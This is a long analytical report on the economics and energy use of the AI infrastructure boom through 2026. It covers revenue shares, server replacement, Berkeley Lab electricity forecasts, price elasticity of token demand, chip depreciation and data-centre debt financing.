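Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, argues that chipmakers take most of the revenue from AI, whereas application companies took most of the revenue from cloud computing. In a 2026 interview with Murawczyk for the Stanford Review, he put AI's yearly revenue at $300 billion for chips, $150 billion for infrastructure and $100 billion for applications, a category in which he seems to include OpenAI and Anthropic. By those figures, chips account for about 55 per cent of the total and applications for 18 per cent.

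These figures add up what each group of companies receives, so they count some dollars more than once. They measure something different from Exponential View's estimate that data-centre operators kept three-quarters of what final customers paid. Both show that the companies that sell AI to users currently keep very little of the money.

Agrawal expects the pattern to reverse because applications are growing so fast, and he thinks it has reversed in every earlier technology boom. Later figures support him on growth. In the interview, he cited rumoured run rates of $45 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for OpenAI, and You and Bye have since reported $65 billion and over $40 billion. But Altimeter has invested in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in being right.

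His comparison may also exaggerate the difference between the two technologies, because it sets a mature cloud industry, with most of its data centres already earning, against AI in the middle of its construction. Chipmakers are bound to take a large share while an industry is building ahead of its revenue. That share could fall because applications grow until they overtake chips, as Agrawal expects, which would resemble the cloud. It could also fall because cloud companies stop buying chips after too few customers appear, which would resemble the telecoms bust.

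### How widely businesses use AI

If two developers buy so much of the computing, it matters how many businesses are their customers. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing companies, the share is above 60 per cent. Use is more common among large companies. Haranas reports that nearly 90 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses. He also reports that Amazon's Fortune 500 customers spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its AI service, in the third quarter as a year earlier. Neither Google nor Amazon has published how much these customers spend.

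There is less evidence that AI makes these businesses more profitable. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. According to Kostov's summary of the Exponential View report, when large American companies present their financial results, they mention AI's effect on their business three or four times as often as in 2023, but most have not reported a measurable effect.

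Customers' spending is growing fast, but oddly the share of companies seeing a profit has stayed flat. One explanation is that the sums are still too small to matter. Exponential View gives the example of Uber, which spends about $1,500 per engineer on AI, an amount hardly noticeable in its accounts. Another is that businesses need time to reorganise their work, as factories did with electric motors. DeLong raises the less comfortable possibility that some companies buy AI now mainly to be ready for better versions later. He doesn't know how common this is and thinks nobody else does either.

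If three-quarters of American businesses have yet to start using AI, demand has a lot of room to grow. But a company that spends very little on AI can also easily stop if the benefits fail to appear. Early cloud customers could judge the benefits more easily, because they could compare their bill with the cost of the servers they no longer had to buy.

### What token counts can and cannot show

Token counts are good evidence that people and their software are using AI more. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Exponential View put the worldwide total at over 30 quadrillion a month, according to Kostov. Jassy said inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, Millward reports. This suggests that AWS's AI business no longer depends mainly on developers' speculative spending on training new models, though some of the inference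 may serve people who pay nothing.

The number of tokens processed is a poor guide to revenue. Agrawal estimates that the price of a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT models has fallen from about $30 to $5 in three years. If customers spend $175 billion a year and the world processes 30 quadrillion tokens a month, average revenue is 49 cents per million tokens. Free users, cheap smaller models and companies' use of AI in their own products probably explain most of the gap between that average and the $5 price. Multiplying the world's tokens by the price of a leading model would therefore overestimate revenue about tenfold.

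Google's figures show how unevenly use can be spread. Over twelve months, more than 2,600 customers used at least 100 billion tokens each, and around 75 of them used at least 10 trillion, according to Haranas. At $5 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $500,000 and 10 trillion would cost $50 million, though large customers probably pay less. If each customer used only the minimum for its group, the 75 largest would account for about three-quarters of the tokens used by all 2,600.

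More tokens don't necessarily mean more useful work, either. According to Kostov's summary, agents use 1,200 times as much computing as chat. An agent that needs five attempts at a task uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once, but the customer is no better off. Amazon claims that its Strands software for running agents cuts the cost of a task by 32 per cent by using tokens more efficiently, with equal or better accuracy. A business that adopted it could get the same work done with fewer tokens.

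## Whether AI replaces existing computing or adds to it

When the cloud boom began, there was a large stock of older, wasteful machines that it could replace. Traditional data centres used 83 TWh less electricity in 2018 than in 2010, according to an estimate that applies Kamiya's shares for each kind of centre to the worldwide totals from Masanet and colleagues. That fall offset nearly nine-tenths of the increase in electricity use by cloud and hyperscale centres.

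If AI has no existing servers to replace, as the cloud did, each new AI data centre adds its whole load to the grid. AI could then need far more electricity and power capacity than the cloud did, even if it were only as successful commercially.

### Ordinary servers and AI chips

Nvidia has long argued that there are old servers to replace, and it expects companies to move work from the ordinary servers they already use to servers with AI chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110 per cent in a year. According to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the company expects growth of roughly 75 per cent in its 2028 financial year. But sales figures don't measure replacement, because Nvidia earns the same from an AI server whether the buyer retires ten old servers or keeps them running.

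Replacement saves electricity only if each AI server retires enough ordinary ones. *How much energy do data centers use?* gives Berkeley Lab's assumptions for a modern server with two processors: 600 watts in operation, and about 36 per cent of maximum power when idle. At 20 per cent utilisation, the average is:

216 + 0.20 × (600 − 216) = 293 watts

A server with four GPUs averages just over 2,000 watts at its peak in the forecast in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the newer edition of the Berkeley Lab study. Such a server would have to take over the work of at least seven ordinary servers to save electricity. It can easily do so for scientific simulations, which need the parallel arithmetic that GPUs do well. Serving web pages or updating customer records needs little parallel arithmetic, so there is no reason to replace most ordinary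 servers.

There is little sign in American server numbers that AI is replacing existing computing. In 2018 the country had 16.3 million servers, nearly all of them ordinary ones without AI chips. By 2024 it had 30.9 million, of which 4.2 million had AI chips. The remaining 26.7 million exceeded the whole 2018 fleet by 64 per cent. Part of this growth came from keeping machines longer. Smith and colleagues assume that the life of an ordinary server rose from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 in 2023, which would increase the number in use by about 30 per cent even if sales had stayed the same. They expect 29.6 million ordinary servers and almost 19 million AI servers in 2030.

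Their forecasts of shipments, which come from the market-research firm IDC, also show both kinds growing:

| Servers shipped in the United States | 2024 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI chips | 1.5m | 4.4m | +193% |
| All others | 4.4m | 6.2m | +41% |
| Total | 5.9m | 10.6m | +80% |

Nvidia is right about machines with four or more ordinary processors, which are a small part of the market. They made up about 4 per cent of shipments in 2018, and Smith and colleagues expect their share to be less than 0.5 per cent in 2030 because companies are moving the demanding work these machines do to AI chips.

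Revenue figures make the replacement look much larger. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, reports from IDC's data that servers with GPUs dominate the market. But AI servers are so expensive that ordinary servers can lose market share by revenue while their numbers grow. DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施* (2026) forecasts that manufacturers will ship 48.6 million server processors worldwide in 2027, of which 35.3 million, or 73 per cent, will go into general-purpose servers.

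New ordinary servers are still replacing old ones. *Server consolidation gets new life as agentic AI strains CPUs* (Faye, 2026) reports Dell's claim that one of its new PowerEdge servers can replace 13 older ones. Thirteen older servers at 365 watts each draw 4.7 kilowatts when working, so if the new one draws 1 kilowatt, the customer frees 3.7 kilowatts. The 13-to-one ratio is the manufacturer's figure and probably a favourable case, but this kind of consolidation is the closest current equivalent to the cloud's savings. Customers short of power are likely to use the freed power for AI, so consolidation may reduce the number of new buildings they need without reducing their electricity bill.

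Companies have a smaller share of their computing left to move out of their own server rooms than they did in 2010. Hyperscale and colocation centres held 74 per cent of American servers in 2023, up from 57 per cent in 2020. The rise somewhat overstates how much non-AI computing moved, because the total includes AI servers, most of which went straight into large data centres.

### Replacing software and human work

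A company can also use AI to write its own customer database and cancel its Salesforce subscription. The company can put the savings towards AI, and Salesforce loses revenue. This doesn't free electricity for AI, because a server still has to store the records and answer the queries. Salesforce runs many customers on shared machines, so losing a small one frees almost no capacity, and the new program may need its own virtual server that is idle most of the day. Replacing subscriptions could therefore slightly increase demand for computing, even before counting the tokens the AI uses to write and maintain the program.

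Human work is a much larger market than existing computing, and AI that takes it over doesn't replace any servers. When AI answers a customer's complaint, the company may save on wages, but it can switch off an employee's laptop at most, so all of the data-centre load is new.

An AI agent doing office work also needs many of the tools an employee would use. It searches files, queries databases and runs programs, mostly on ordinary servers, and can do so faster than a person and at any hour.

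### How AI increases demand for ordinary servers

Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in his April letter to shareholders that customers who expand their use of AI also consume many more non-AI services. According to Fitzgerald, Jassy told analysts in October that AWS sees "a corresponding increase in core consumption" when customers invest in AI, and that he expects the link to strengthen as they put more AI into everyday use.

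His statement is plausible but hard to check, because Amazon publishes no figures on how customers' AI spending affects their non-AI spending. A correlation between the two would not prove that one causes the other, since fast-growing customers would probably buy more of both.

The processor market provides evidence from outside Amazon. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes rising demand for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, to AI agents. *AI shift to inference boosts CPU server demand across the supply chain* (Lee, 2026) reports that the shift from training to inference has spread demand beyond AI chips. By July the component shortage had reached CPUs, and Chinese cloud and internet companies were under pressure to commit to long-term purchases, according to *Server CPUs are AI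 boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026).

Agents need CPUs inside AI servers too. While the GPU runs the model, CPUs schedule the steps and keep track of what the agent has done. *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (Swain, 2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas found that work with many steps creates bottlenecks between CPUs and GPUs. DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to fit more CPUs for each GPU as a result, and forecasts that shipments of CPUs for AI servers will rise by 84 per cent in 2027, to 9.8 million.

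If AI chips were replacing ordinary servers on a large scale, CPUs should be in surplus. They are in short supply instead, so AI is probably increasing demand for ordinary computing as well as for AI computing. The shortage is an imprecise measure of demand, though, because DIGITIMES attributes it partly to limited chip-making capacity and memory, and worried buyers may be ordering more than they need.

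### The Berkeley Lab forecasts

Berkeley Lab's 2024 study shows that electricity use by American data centres began rising well before ChatGPT appeared. The study estimates that they used 58 TWh in 2014, lower than an earlier estimate of 70 TWh, and that their use stayed near 60 TWh through 2016. It then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, when it made up 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity use.

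In Berkeley Lab's study, electricity use by AI servers rose from 2 TWh in 2017 to 40 TWh in 2023, an increase equal to about a third of the total rise of 116 TWh since 2016. Including an average share of cooling and power losses brings it to nearly half. These figures support a weaker claim than the lab's own summary, which attributes the growth since 2017 largely to AI servers. Ordinary servers, storage and other equipment account for the rest, so the energy savings of the cloud years were already falling behind the growth in computing work before the AI boom began.

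The study's range for 2028 is 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7 to 12 per cent of American electricity. Koomey and Masanet, who helped write it, had already documented the cloud's efficiency gains, so they were unlikely to overlook the possibility of more.

The 2026 edition slightly lowers the estimates for recent years, mainly because companies bought fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than earlier data showed. It estimates that electricity use was 192 TWh in 2024 and forecasts 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. AI servers would account for 55 per cent of the 2030 total, excluding the electricity used to cool them.

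The forecast increase of 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030 is more than twice what all American data centres used in 2024. Even if AI took over all their work without using any more electricity, the saving would offset only 42 per cent of the increase.

Smith and colleagues also calculate how the result changes with their assumptions:

| Change to the central forecast | Electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|
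| None | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs | 664 TWh |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh |
| Lowest and highest assumptions combined | 521–843 TWh |

None of these cases includes a collapse in demand for AI or a technical breakthrough. The model takes the number of machines from sales forecasts, so it shows what the equipment would use if companies bought it, but it cannot predict whether customers will want that much computing.

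IDC's estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half between successive releases, while its revenue forecast rose, because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. The central forecast also assumes that every custom AI chip goes to an American data centre, which certainly overstates the number. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and forecast only about 430 TWh for 2030.

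Using 649 TWh a year means drawing 74 GW on average. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres draw on average half the power their grid connections can supply, so the data centres would need connections for 148 GW. If inference servers were busier, electricity use would rise to 782 TWh a year, but the data centres would not need more grid capacity because the equipment would be the same.

### The case that efficiency will restrain growth again

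Forecasters have badly overestimated data centres' electricity use before. *How much energy do data centers use?* describes a 2015 paper that predicted 1,200 TWh worldwide in 2020, three to six times the credible estimates for that year. The page warns against extrapolating AI's electricity use in the same way, since developers are making smaller and more efficient models and hardware is improving. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding other development costs. The page still projects that total electricity use will rise because people are using AI so much more.

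Better cooling saved a lot of electricity in the cloud years, but it can save little more now. American AI data centres had an average power usage effectiveness of 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating all the electricity that goes to cooling and power losses would reduce their use by less than 13 per cent.

Busier servers could save more. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers are 80 per cent busy when training models, but only 20 per cent busy on inference by 2030, about the same as servers in companies' own data centres. Operators need enough machines for the moments when many users send requests at once. If an AI server draws its full rated power when busy and 20 per cent of it when idle, its average draw is:

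- at 20 per cent utilisation: 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 36 per cent of rated power
- at 40 per cent utilisation: 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 52 per cent of rated power

The server does twice as much work for 44 per cent more electricity, so electricity per unit of work falls by 28 per cent. The operator also needs half as many servers for the same work, which would reduce demand for chips and buildings even more than demand for electricity.

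These utilisation rates come from conversations with industry experts, and few measurements confirm them. They are compatible with Jassy's statement that AWS sells capacity almost as fast as it installs it, because a customer can rent a server and leave it mostly idle. But spreading demand evenly through the day may be harder than it was for the early cloud. If most people use AI during the same working hours, pooling their demand saves little unless operators can run enough less urgent work at night.

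The largest savings have probably come from better models and the software that runs them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Meta expects to improve the cost efficiency of Muse, its AI agent, more than tenfold within a year, according to Fitzgerald. Neither figure measures electricity use, and competition caused some of the fall in prices, but a 1,000-fold fall is hard to explain unless each answer now needs far less computing.

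So far, users have taken much of the benefit of cheaper models in the form of better answers. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly constant in 2025 because customers moved to more capable models as older ones became cheaper. Smith and colleagues expect growth in demand to more than offset gains in chip efficiency. Amazon has an incentive to save electricity, but it still expects to double AWS's power capacity by the end of 2027.

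AI's electricity use is harder to contain than the cloud's was because AI is growing faster. Between 2010 and 2018, computing work grew by about 26 per cent a year, but electricity use per instance fell by 20 per cent a year, which almost cancelled out the growth. Traffic from other companies' software to Google's models grew by 40 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept growing at that quarterly rate for a year, electricity use per token would have to fall by 74 per cent to keep total use level.

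### How much more people use AI when it gets cheaper

Greater efficiency can increase the use of a resource. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Whether this Jevons paradox applies to AI depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent.

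According to Kostov's summary, Exponential View found that every 10 per cent fall in the price of tokens raises their use by 12 to 18 per cent. For price changes this large, the elasticity is best calculated with logarithms:

ln(1.12) ÷ ln(1/0.9) = 1.08 and ln(1.18) ÷ ln(1/0.9) = 1.57

If the price halves, use is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. Suppose that the whole price cut comes from efficiency, so that each token needs half as much computing as before. The amount of computing then changes by half as much as use is multiplied:

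| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.62 times | 0.81 times |
| 1.00 | 2.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 1.08 | 2.11 times | 1.05 times |
| 1.57 | 2.97 times | 1.49 times |

Greater efficiency reduces the total amount of computing if the elasticity is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1. Exponential View's range therefore runs from almost no change to a 50% increase. If the price falls only because developers accept lower profits, each token needs as much computing as before, so computing grows as fast as use at any elasticity.

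The estimate is too uncertain to show which of these outcomes to expect. Kostov's summary does not include the method behind it. If Exponential View simply compared falling prices with rising use over time, it would have counted growth caused by better models and new products as an effect of price cuts.

Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies offer the same open models at different prices. They compared companies offering an identical model on the same day, which ruled out differences in model quality. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated a price elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

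This figure is probably too high for the market as a whole, because a company that cuts its price gains customers from others selling the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper companies automatically. The researchers conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to apply in the short run, but leave open that it may apply over several years, because businesses need time to find new uses for cheap AI. Three of the four researchers worked at Amazon or Microsoft, which would both benefit if cheaper AI led to much more computing, so the finding does not favour their employers.

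More recent data also suggests a weak response to price. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a corporate-spending company, showing that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in early September 2026, 41 per cent less than in March. In August, the top 1 per cent of spenders, who provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent. From the start of August, OpenAI's average price fell by 38 per cent and Anthropic's by 22 per cent. If the price these customers paid fell by 30 per cent, their use per employee rose by about 29 per cent (0.90 ÷ 0.70 = 1.29), which gives an elasticity of 0.7.

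One month is too short to establish a trend, and people take holidays in August. Part of the price fall came from customers switching to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from 53 per cent to 45 per cent between early August and September, whereas Demirer and colleagues found the reverse pattern in 2025. If the shift to cheaper models lasts, it will restrain electricity use, because smaller models need less computing for each token.

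The short-run elasticity is therefore probably below 1, while the long-run elasticity could be higher. But price explains only part of AI's growth. Agrawal estimates that the price of OpenAI's tokens fell to a sixth in three years. Even at an elasticity of 1.57, that price drop would multiply use by about 17, whereas Google's token count rose 330-fold in two years. The two figures cover different companies, but the gap is so large that better models, agents and AI features in existing products must have mattered more than price. Total computing could therefore keep growing even with an elasticity well below 1, as long as developers keep finding new uses for AI.

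## Whether the investment can be paid back in time

Growing use of AI will repay the builders only if customers pay enough while the equipment is still worth running. Unlike fibre or buildings, chips lose value within a few years. Newer chips do more work per dollar and per unit of electricity, so customers pay less and less for time on old ones.

Most of the money goes on equipment that ages quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, according to company statements that Fitzgerald quotes. Alphabet generally expects this equipment to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years.

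### What one year's spending has to earn

The four hyperscalers' capex guidance for 2026 averages about $730 billion. If all of it were split in Alphabet's proportions, $474.5 billion would go on servers and networking and $255.5 billion on buildings. With lives of six years for the first and 25 for the second, one year's share of the cost, or depreciation, would be:

474.5 ÷ 6 + 255.5 ÷ 25 = 79.1 + 10.2 = $89 billion

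If the chips and the equipment around them were useful for only three years, the figure would be $168 billion. The life of the buildings matters much less, since cutting it from 25 years to 15 would add only $7 billion.

Revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and other running costs. If these take 40 cents of each dollar, the companies break even when the other 60 cents covers depreciation. To earn an operating margin of 35 per cent, slightly less than AWS and Google Cloud earned in the third quarter, they have to cover depreciation with only 25 cents of each dollar.

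| Useful life of servers | Yearly depreciation | Yearly revenue to break even | Yearly revenue for a 35% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $89bn | $149bn | $357bn |
| 5 years | $105bn | $175bn | $420bn |
| 4 years | $129bn | $215bn | $515bn |
| 3 years | $168bn | $281bn | $674bn |

A 35 per cent margin is more than investors strictly need. With six-year servers, it would yield a profit of $125 billion a year, or 17 per cent of the money invested, so an acceptable result lies between the last two columns. The figures also depend heavily on running costs. If those took 50 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 40, a 35 per cent margin on six-year servers would require annual revenue of $595 billion.

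Recent growth gives a rough idea of whether such sums are within reach. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its cloud revenue at $63.9 billion for the quarter to September 2026, up 30 per cent. Microsoft's cloud business, AWS and Google Cloud together added about $173 billion of annualised revenue in a year. Much of the equipment behind this growth dates from 2025. *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public, says the four hyperscalers were due to spend around $400 billion on AI that year. The three cloud businesses therefore added about 43 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar the four companies planned to spend.

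Under the table's assumptions, each dollar spent has to bring in 20 cents a year to break even if servers last six years, and 38 cents if they last three. If the 2026 spending does as well as the 2025 spending did, it will pay off comfortably in the first case and barely in the second. That may be optimistic, because Microsoft's cloud revenue includes office software, some of the new revenue comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, and expensive memory means a dollar buys less computing in 2026 than in 2025. However, the 43 cents leaves out advertising revenue, which is the main way Meta earns a return on its share of the spending.

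The example covers a single year's purchases. If the companies went on spending the same amount each year, yearly depreciation would eventually reach $474.5 billion whether the servers lasted three years or six. With six-year servers, though, the companies would have twice as many machines in use to earn back that amount.

### How long chips stay useful

The companies now depreciate their servers over a longer period. Tunguz (2025) compares their policies in *Circular Financing*. Before 2020, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all used about three years. By 2025, Microsoft and Google used six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon moved to six in 2024 but went back to five in 2025. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four.

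Assuming a longer life for servers raises a company's reported profit in the early years without changing the cash it has spent. In the example above, using a life of six years instead of three adds $79 billion to the first year's profit. If the servers then became useless after three years, the companies would have to write off the remaining half of the purchase cost.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that the industry was inflating its profits by understating depreciation. He said companies were assuming that chips last much longer than the two or three years between major generations. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because of how long they stay in use, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. Both had money at stake, since Burry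 was betting against Nvidia's shares and Nvidia sells the chips.

Some of the argument is about chips breaking down. Tunguz cites an unnamed Google architect who expects AI chips at 60 to 70 per cent utilisation to last one or two years, three at most. He also cites a failure rate of 9 per cent a year while Meta was training Llama 3, which doesn't fit well with the architect's estimate. At that rate, 57 per cent of the chips would still be working after six years, even without repairs.

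Falling rents are probably a bigger threat than breakdowns. In the earlier example of Amazon's cash cycle, a good investment of $100 brought in $30 a year for six years, or $180. If the rent started at $30 but fell by 30 per cent a year, the same equipment would bring in only $88 over the six years, $66 of it in the first three. Old chips could then keep running, as Nvidia says, and still lose most of their value early, as Burry says. By the end of the third year, the chips would have earned three-quarters of their six-year total, but the usual accounting method, which charges the same amount every year, would have recorded only half their cost.

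Shortages have supported rents so far. On Microsoft's (2026) July earnings call, Amy Hood said that spot-market prices, which customers pay for capacity at short notice, showed that demand exceeded supply. That counts against the idea that chips are losing value quickly, but she gave no figures, and in a shortage customers will pay well even for old chips. Resale prices would be a better test of a chip's value in its later years, because the buyer of a four-year-old server pays only for its remaining useful life.

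A shortage of electricity can shorten the time a chip stays in use, even while a shortage of chips lengthens it. Suppose an old rack earns $1 million a year after running costs, and a new one drawing the same power would earn $3 million a year and cost $6 million to buy. Over five years the new rack would earn $15 million, or $9 million after its purchase price, compared with at most $5 million from the old one. An owner with no spare power would therefore earn more by replacing the old rack, even if it still works and makes money.

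### Microsoft's spending on short-lived equipment

Microsoft's spending has shifted towards equipment with short lives. CIO Dive reported that "short-lived assets", mainly processors and AI chips, took roughly half of its capex in the quarter to September 2025. Microsoft put the share at about two-thirds for the quarter to June 2026. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, put it at about three-quarters for the following quarter. If all four hyperscalers spent three-quarters of their capex on such assets, depreciation on $730 billion would be $99 billion a year with servers written off over six years, and $190 billion with servers written off over three.

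Part of this shift comes from higher memory and storage prices, and part from a change in accounting. In July Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Accountants treat a lease much like a purchase if it covers most of an asset's life. A 15-year lease covers a data centre's whole life under the old estimate, but only three-fifths of it under the new one. More of Microsoft's future data-centre leases will therefore be excluded from its capex, although it will still pay the rent. This lowers total capex and makes short-lived equipment a larger share of what remains.

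Hood presents the shift as protection against overbuilding. Asked in July what Microsoft would do if the industry had overbuilt, she said it could slow its purchases of chips, which are its largest cost and arrive relatively quickly. It can also delay fitting out a building until customers need it. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that she had earlier said Microsoft matches its short-lived equipment to the length of customers' contracts.

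This flexibility is useful, but it applies only to chips Microsoft has not yet bought. Microsoft's commercial backlog has an average duration of 2.3 years, less than half a server's six-year accounting life. The average includes office software, so contracts for AI computing may run longer. Unless they run for about six years, the company will have to find new customers for machines that are no longer the best available.

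Other companies may have less room to slow down. Fitzgerald reports that by the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, along with $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments alone are more than four times its planned capex for 2026. They cover several years and include energy and inventory. It is unclear how much Alphabet could cancel.

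Delays use up a chip's life too. A chip that waits six months for power loses a twelfth of its six-year life before it earns anything. Microsoft says that over the year to June it nearly halved the time between delivery and first use in its largest regions.

### From spare cash to borrowed money

Amazon paid for the early cloud with cash from its other businesses. The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the AI build-out in much the same way, but their spare cash is running out. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70 per cent from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Three months before, it had been $151 billion.

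Amazon's free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, so the other three companies together still had about $105 billion. The four companies' existing businesses are not failing. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 29 per cent to $168 billion, but its purchases of property and equipment rose much faster. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027.

Alphabet has begun to raise money from investors on a large scale. Its capex equalled 121 per cent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and Rijo reports that it raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and $28.7 billion by issuing debt. Together, that is more than four times the quarter's $9.1 billion cash shortfall. Construction caused only part of the shortfall, since Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for its sales of TPU systems. But its guidance implies capex of $63–73 billion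 in the fourth quarter, so it will need much of the money soon.

Hyperscalers were already borrowing more in 2025. According to Michigan Public, Goldman Sachs analysts found that they had taken on $121 billion of debt in a year, more than four times the usual amount. Morgan Stanley expected large technology companies to spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028 and to cover only half of it from their own cash. By November 2026 the bank was forecasting nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide for the year, more than double the 2025 total (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*).

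### Debt outside the hyperscalers' accounts

Some of the borrowing does not appear on the balance sheet of the company that uses the data centre. The technology company and an investment firm set up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, which borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to the technology company. According to Tunguz, the owners usually provide 10 to 30 per cent of the funding, and the rest comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

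Meta owns a fifth of a Louisiana data centre and uses all of its computing power. The investment firm Blue Owl arranged a $27 billion loan for the project. The loan stays off Meta's balance sheet, but Meta keeps much of the risk, because its rent supports the debt and it would owe Blue Owl a multibillion-dollar payment if it stopped using the data centre.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, says that the energy company Enron used similar vehicles before it collapsed in 2001, but that today's companies are not hiding them. Investors can find the arrangements, though they have to look beyond reported debt to judge how much a company owes.

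Because the owners put little of their own money into these vehicles, lenders can also lose money if the tenant cannot pay. For example, a $10 billion data centre might have $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders. If the tenant fails and the building and chips sell for $6 billion, the owners lose everything and the lenders lose $2 billion. A tenant as rich as Meta is unlikely to fail, but a young AI developer with enormous commitments gives lenders much less security.

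### Tighter lending in autumn 2026

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, depends on borrowing far more than the hyperscalers do. It signs leases of 15 years or more on data centres and rents out the capacity under shorter contracts, according to a New York Times report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If customers leave or demand lower prices when those contracts end, CoreWeave still owes the rent. Some investors compare it to WeWork, which rented offices in the same way and went bankrupt, though CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

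Investors became much more worried about this in October. A bond's yield, the yearly return at its current market price, rises when investors sell the bond. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bonds CoreWeave had issued in June at 9.675 per cent were yielding about 15 per cent by mid-October. The average for risky companies' bonds was 8.41 per cent, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63 per cent for the chance of CoreWeave defaulting within five years. If that estimate comes from market prices, as such estimates usually do, it probably overstates the real chance, because investors also demand payment for bearing the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive called the sell-off irrational, and its shares recovered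 somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company.

A higher market yield shows roughly what new borrowing would cost CoreWeave, but it does not change the interest on bonds the company has already sold. The table gives the yearly payment needed to repay a $100 loan with interest before the equipment stops being useful. It assumes a 5 per cent rate for a financially strong company.

| Useful life of equipment | 5% interest | 9.675% interest | 15% interest |
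|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $19.70 | $22.70 | $26.40 |
| 3 years | $36.70 | $40.00 | $43.80 |

Borrowing at 15 per cent puts CoreWeave at a clear disadvantage to a hyperscaler with the same chips, but overestimating how long the chips will last would cost more. For every $100 borrowed over six years, raising the interest rate from 9.675 to 15 per cent adds $3.70 to the annual payment, while halving the chips' useful life adds more than $17.

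The strain has spread beyond CoreWeave. Parekh lists several other borrowers in difficulty:

- SB Energy, which belongs mostly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, needs $174 billion to deliver $430 billion of contracted revenue, mostly from OpenAI. It has not completed a data centre, and it has put its stock-market listing on hold.
- Nebius has raised perhaps 20 per cent of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 GW of capacity.
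- Nscale, a British neocloud, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, which can withdraw if a large project in West Virginia runs late. It had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August and planned nearly 500,000.
- Oracle's Stargate project in New Mexico has $18 billion of debt tied to it, and investors have become wary of some of that debt.

Parekh reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell by 80 per cent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. But June was unusually high. Minevich's figure for January to May is nearly $236 billion, or about $47 billion a month. If the two counts are comparable, September's borrowing was about half that monthly average, a serious slowdown, though companies could still borrow. In the telecoms bust, by contrast, Tunguz says that billions of dollars were available to new telephone companies in January 2001 and nothing by April.

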